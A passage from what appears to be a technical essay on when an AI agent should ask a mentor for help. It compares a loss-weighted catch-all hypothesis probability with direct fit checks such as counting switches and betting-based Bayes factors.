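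The designer therefore has to supply the loss from asking, the expected loss if the agent acts on a list that leaves out the truth, and the chance that the mentor would prevent that loss. Jaynes makes the same point about testing widgets. When to stop and reject a box depends on the consequences of each mistake and the cost of more tests, so probability theory alone doesn't determine it. Golden Handcuffs supplies the expected loss by assuming a reward of −L, which leads to its threshold of 2/(L + 1).

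A threshold implies a value for G even if the designer never chose one. Under the simple rule above, a threshold of 50% is correct only if acting on an incomplete list costs twice as much as asking, which is far too optimistic for most robots. With a possible loss of $1,000 and a question that costs $1, the threshold should be 0.1%. An agent with a 1% reserve would then ask before it had seen any data, and would keep asking until ordinary experience had reduced the reserve tenfold. Whether that is sensible depends on how good the 1% estimate was, and a log of only 100 past incidents is too small to reliably distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

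Giving each action its own loss can reduce the number of questions. A robot might ask about moving a cup only if the catch-all's share reached 20%, but ask about turning on the microwave at 0.1%. The designer needs to know which actions could do serious harm, but not how the harm would happen.

### Checking the fit directly

A designer could also drop the prior share and check the explicit hypotheses' predictions directly. Under the fair-coin hypothesis, each toss after the first has an even chance of differing from the one before. If the agent counts these switches, eight alternating tosses are enough to reject the hypothesis at the 1% level, since seven switches in a row have a probability of 1/128. However, someone has to decide to count switches.

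The Bayes factor x/m can also serve as a check. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) interprets it as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis at the odds it implies. A gambler who starts with $1 and divides it between heads and tails in the stand-in's proportions has x/m dollars after the data. If the coin is fair, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $100 is at most 1% by Ville's inequality, which *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) also uses.

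The word "ever" matters for an agent that checks after every observation. An ordinary test at the 1% level, repeated after every toss, will eventually reject a fair coin. The betting check and an ordinary catch-all trigger that uses the same stand-in both avoid this problem. With τ at 1% and a threshold of one half, the agent asks for help when the gambler reaches $99, so without fixed share the two alarms are practically the same.

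The share gives an agent a probability for the catch-all. The agent can multiply this probability by a loss to decide whether to ask, or use it to hedge its forecasts between the list and the stand-in. It cannot do either with a p-value or the gambler's winnings alone. But the share also depends on τ. Winnings of $99 correspond to a share of 50% if τ is 1%, 92% if τ is 10%, and 0.01% if τ is one in a million. If nobody has a good reason for choosing one τ over another, the share contains no more evidence than the winnings do.

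The two methods can work together. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) recommends that machines which form and test scientific theories use posterior predictive checks and anomaly detection alongside posterior probabilities, because the most probable model on an incomplete list may still be inadequate. An agent could ask for help when either a check fails or the expected loss from acting exceeds the loss from asking. The checks would catch some errors that the catch-all's share misses because the stand-in predicts the data no better than the listed hypotheses do, as with the alternating coin. The share would help the agent decide when a moderate misfit is worth the mentor's time.
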